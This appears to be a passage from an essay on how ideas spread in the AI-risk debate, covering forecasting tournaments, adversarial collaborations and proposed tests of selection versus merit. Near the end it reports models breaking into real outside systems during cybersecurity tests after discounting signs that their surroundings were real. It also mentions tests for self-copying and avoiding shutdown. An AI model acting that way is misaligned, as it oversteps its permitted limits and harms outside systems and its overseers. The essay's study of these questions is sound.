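Another reader objected that Kulveit's argument proves too much, since most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa people to spread them, yet haven't evolved to destroy the Xhosa. When an idea no longer depends on a group's survival, selection stops protecting that group, but it doesn't favour the group's destruction unless the harm itself helps the idea spread. Kulveit thinks the most likely danger is an idea of this kind, which persuades people to spend their money and effort on having AI systems repeat it.

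Social media raises a similar difficulty, because platforms already copy posts without being harmed by them and keep them available whatever happens to the people who wrote them. Books have done much the same for centuries. If carriers that ideas can't harm were enough to let ruinous ideas spread, we should have seen more of them by now. Kulveit could answer that people still do the selecting on a platform, since it mostly promotes what they respond to, whereas AI systems could also write new versions and choose among them. That answer depends on AI systems doing much of the choosing, but people did a lot of it in the cases of glue, Sydney and the spiral personas.

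An idea that spreads well among AI systems could harm people in this way only if it also persuaded them. Just as most bat viruses can't infect humans, ideas shaped by copying between AI systems might seem like gibberish to people, as much of the spiral talk did. The advice about glue spread as far as it did partly because it sounded like something a person would say.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most developed objection. He argues that even if AI systems produce most of our culture, people will still be its consumers, and as long as people own most of the wealth, producers will have to please them. People who fall for harmful ideas will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who flourish. People would also rather pay for AI systems that do them good, which puts some selection pressure even on the ideas that AI systems exchange with one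 another.

Davidson accepts part of Kulveit's case. In the past, a group that adopted a ruinous ideology became less productive and lost out to its rivals. Once AI does the work, that check disappears and only consumers' choices remain. Davidson also thinks deeply anti-human cultures could develop if people lost their wealth and legal protection.

The main reply to Davidson is that culture also shapes what consumers want. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. Kulveit adds that if the Xhosa had held a vote, they would have voted to kill their cattle. Wealth did not protect them from this belief either. Few people had more cattle to lose than their king, Sarhili, whose enthusiastic support Peires describes as crucial to the movement.

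Still, about one man in seven refused. According to Bradford and Qotole, some of them rejected Nongqawuse on principle because they had learned to distrust seers. People need experience to acquire that kind of resistance, and *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI could produce new versions of harmful ideas faster than people learn to recognise them.

Davidson expects truthful AI assistants to help by warning people before they make disastrous mistakes. But he also describes a possible future where most people prefer assistants that play down such warnings, and where they ignore rigorous studies showing that those assistants reason badly. Developers who train assistants on their users' approval would be giving these people what they want.

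## How could one tell selection from merit in the AI debate?

Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains successionism by the inner conflicts it relieves. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in a comment that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. Ngo did not dispute the general theory, since he thinks people underrate how powerfully ideas spread. He objected that Kulveit explained his opponents' beliefs before answering their arguments, which turned the theory into a weapon. Each side had been psychologising the other for some time, and Ngo saw the essay as a more sophisticated way of calling one's opponents neurotic.

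Ngo would have preferred one essay on how sets of ideas spread, neutral enough for both sides to accept, and another answering successionism on its merits. An essay about successionism's appeal would come only after those two. He admitted he had done something similar when he used "wokeness" to introduce a general idea about power. He had become reluctant to send that essay to people who might not share his politics.

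Kulveit replied that when he explains the theory in the abstract, readers don't see the point. He agreed that he could have used several cases instead of one. He also had overlapping concerns about the ideas surrounding AI doom and some notes on them, but thought the subject was less neglected because Valentine had already written about it.

He added that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. If so, this effect doesn't show whether the ideology is true. If such an essay makes six in ten people with a false belief doubt it, and six in ten people with a true belief doubt theirs, a reader who starts to doubt has learned nothing about whether her belief is true. She could rewrite the essay about the opposite view, and if the result is just as convincing, neither version gives her a reason to change sides.

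Both sides should face the same questions. Someone who discounts the case for AI risk because a close community spent years improving it should also ask who has been improving the arguments that there is little to worry about. If AI developers are suspected of believing whatever suits them, the same suspicion should apply to people whose jobs depend on AI being seen as dangerous. The answers may still differ between the two sides. But another of Kulveit's readers complained that people who mainly want to discredit their opponents have little use for experiments or for predictions that could fail.

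### Tests that either side could fail

Researchers could track how arguments change over time. Koçak and colleagues have already sorted the premises in podcast debates about AI risk into definitions, facts, causes and moral claims. Applying the same method to dated essays and interviews would show when each premise appears and disappears. If people keep arguments for their merit, a premise should fade soon after evidence against it emerges. If they keep arguments for their persuasiveness, premises should change when the audience does, such as when an argument moves from technical blogs to television, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

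Selection and merit often predict the same thing, because evidence against a premise also makes it less persuasive to anyone who has heard the evidence. They are easier to tell apart when specialists know of a problem with a premise and the public doesn't. If the premise disappears from technical papers but stays popular on television, the evidence doesn't explain its popularity. Both sides of the AI debate have premises that may fit this pattern, such as the sudden leap to superintelligence and the claim that only outsiders are worried.

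Another test would compare volunteers with people assigned to hear the whole case. If drop-out filtering is at work, volunteers who reach the end will accept the case much more often than the assigned listeners. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Either persuasion or drop-out filtering could explain this, and only assigning people to hear the case can separate the two. Researchers should also assign people to hear the case against the danger.

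A survey at a Harvard lecture in March 2026 shows how little we can learn from volunteers. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about extinction risk from AI, then answered questions for about 50 minutes, including counterarguments collected by his host, Greg Kestin. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 89 of about 180 people completed surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similar rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

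This pattern could arise because the argument works only on people who haven't heard the replies, or because the argument is sound and the experts had presumably taken it into account years before. The audience was also unusual. Its estimate of the risk started at about 50 per cent, whereas the median AI researcher answering a similar question in 2023 had said 5 per cent, though the Harvard version told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. There was no comparison group, people may have wanted to please the speaker, and the speaker helped to write the study. Drop-out filtering predicts that people who know more about the subject will be more worried. Before the talk, they were not significantly more worried than the rest, but people with no interest in the danger had probably not attended.

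Paid critics could show how much scrutiny each case has had. Suppose two teams work separately on the same case and each finds 20 serious objections. If 16 are the same, there are probably about 20 × 20 ÷ 16 = 25 in total, and the teams have found nearly all of them. If only four are the same, the estimate rises to 100, and the teams have missed most of them. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It underestimates the total when some objections are much harder to find than others, as they surely are here. Comparing the teams' objections with those already in print would then show whether unpaid critics had missed much.

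It would also help to know whether an argument's popularity depends on how easily people can check it. Raters who don't know how popular each premise is could judge how hard it would be for a listener to check, while specialists judge how strong it is. If checking weeds out weak arguments, then among the premises that are easy to check, the stronger ones should be more popular. If this is true of those premises but not of the rest, persuasiveness probably determines which of the rest survive. The difficulty is finding specialists whom both sides would accept.

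### Paid to persuade

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid people who disagreed about AI risk to try to persuade each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. Participants who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted the others' forecasts well could earn bonuses. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

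Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if people were methodically sifting evidence. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely when the date they might be proved wrong was further away. In support of this second explanation, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how much AI risk the other participants saw in the long run.

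This evidence is suggestive, but someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people has no reason to make extreme forecasts about the next two years. Misjudging other people's opinions of AI is also different from misjudging AI. And the sceptics' forecast was just as untested, since nobody will know before 2100 whether 0.38 per cent was too low.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* point out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts' median therefore comes from an unusual group. Some participants blamed the format for how little the forecasts moved. They argued in written threads, and one recalled waiting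 more than a week for replies.

The figures may also depend on the format in which people give them. When the institute surveyed the public, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than those of people who used percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probability, but the tournament didn't test this.

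### Eight weeks with the other side

Some critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for AI risk. The institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The organisers assigned the sceptics a long series of essays arguing for concern and arranged for them to question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Members of the two groups also met in pairs, in about 35 hours of moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

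The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The gap remained under a milder definition, in which AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period at some point before 2100. The sceptics' median for that outcome was 1 per cent, and the worried group's was 32 per cent.

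Even the fall from 25 to 20 owed little to the sceptics' arguments. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates. Three said this was because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that humanity would survive, and the last gave no reason.

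Eighty hours of arguments for AI risk moved the sceptics by only 0.02 percentage points. The shift should have been larger if selection had made those arguments almost irresistible to clever people, as Cegłowski suspects, or if the sceptics had simply never heard a sound and compelling case. The arguments for calm did little better on the worried group. People's prior beliefs seem to have mattered far more than anything they heard, so differences in who joins each camp may explain more of the dispute than the persuasiveness of either side's arguments.

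However, the project was a hard test for any argument, because all 11 sceptics came from the earlier tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent. Anyone whom the arguments had already moved very far would probably not have qualified as a sceptic. It is also common for people in such projects to keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on other disputes. About 34 per cent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

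Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists mostly matched. The worried participants knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted theoretical arguments without real examples.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the lists did differ on one important point. Sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Worried participants thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive, and the sceptics' summary of their case left this out. The choice between these views can matter more than any of the probabilities. Suppose there are five independent safeguards, each with a 75 per cent chance of working. If any one of them is enough to prevent a catastrophe,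 the chance of catastrophe is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 per cent. If all five have to work, it is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 per cent.

The worried participants also gave more weight to long theoretical arguments than the sceptics did. Another reader suggested that they had to, because they were predicting a break with precedent, while people who expect no break can point to the past. A third reader thought this was probably right but didn't justify relying on such arguments. In this reader's view, long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that doesn't persuade clever people with excellent forecasting records is probably wrong too. The reader added that the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds, while people who work on AI safety would have to give up the belief that they are doing some of the most important work in history. This is a serious argument if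 skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to AI.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself independently and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that a real demonstration would move them more than theory had, and the worried group said that years without one would reassure them. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

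That is partly arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't coherently give more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising it to 1 per cent, because that possibility alone would put her current estimate above 0.1 per cent. More surprisingly, one of the most informative developments for each group was whether its own peers changed their minds. Trusting well-informed colleagues is often sensible, but if everyone waits for everyone else, a group can be slow to respond to evidence that each member would have found convincing alone.

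### What events have tested

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports on 38 of the 172. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent. For the actual results on three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given chances of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent, and experts 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent.

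Each of these four results was between two and four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. All four have largely the same cause, which is that AI models improved faster than most people expected. The combined likelihood ratio is therefore probably much closer to the ratio for a single result than to the figure of about 65 that four independent results would give. The evidence also concerns how fast AI improves, not how dangerous it is. Across the resolved questions on all subjects, participants' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their views on long-term risk.

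Events seem to have changed informed people's views more than arguments did. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has no persuasion stage. In the survey results published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and the rise of humans 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between them more than halved in nine months. However, the panellists were predicting AI's importance rather than its danger, and they had presumably continued to hear arguments between the surveys.

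Rapid progress counts against people who dismiss the danger because they think AI will stay too weak to matter. One of METR's measures is the longest software task, timed by how long a skilled human takes, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. The record stood at an hour and a half in April 2026, and a model from Anthropic raised it to just over three hours in May. The panel's experts had expected about 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

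Many sceptics never based their case on AI remaining weak. In the 2023 project, the median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, slightly more than the median worried participant did. But the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, while the worried group expected this in 2045. The two groups gave fairly similar chances that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the worried group. Faster progress makes the 2450 date harder to defend, but it doesn't settle whether people could keep control of such systems.

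Experts' estimates of danger also depend on how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Superforecasters were more likely than experts (70 per cent compared with 62) to expect a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

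In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. These cases are some evidence for the claim that AI systems may pursue goals recklessly, and against the sceptics' expectation that AI will stay within the limits its developers intend.

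The incidents support less of the argument for grave risk than a retelling might suggest. The models were carrying out attacks that people had assigned them, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so the incidents don't show that AI will seek power for itself or resist being switched off. They also count against the version of the argument in which disaster comes without warning, since people noticed these failures and could respond.

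In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of that July, the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. This is evidence against the view that those models were likely to cause a catastrophe. It offers little support for the view that engineers will keep AI safe, because further progress removes the protection that limited capabilities provide.

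Events have only partly tested whether governments will act on warnings. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, which shows that a government can intervene quickly. But the models were available again by 1 July, and restricting a product for a few weeks is much easier than getting rival countries to stop building more powerful models.

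No event so far has tested whether an AI system able to defeat human opposition would try to, or whether people would recognise such a system before it gained that ability. Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms depends on what funders and legislators do, so the behaviour of AI systems cannot settle it. Successionism is even harder to test, because people with a complete record of what AI systems do would still disagree about whether a world without humans could be good.
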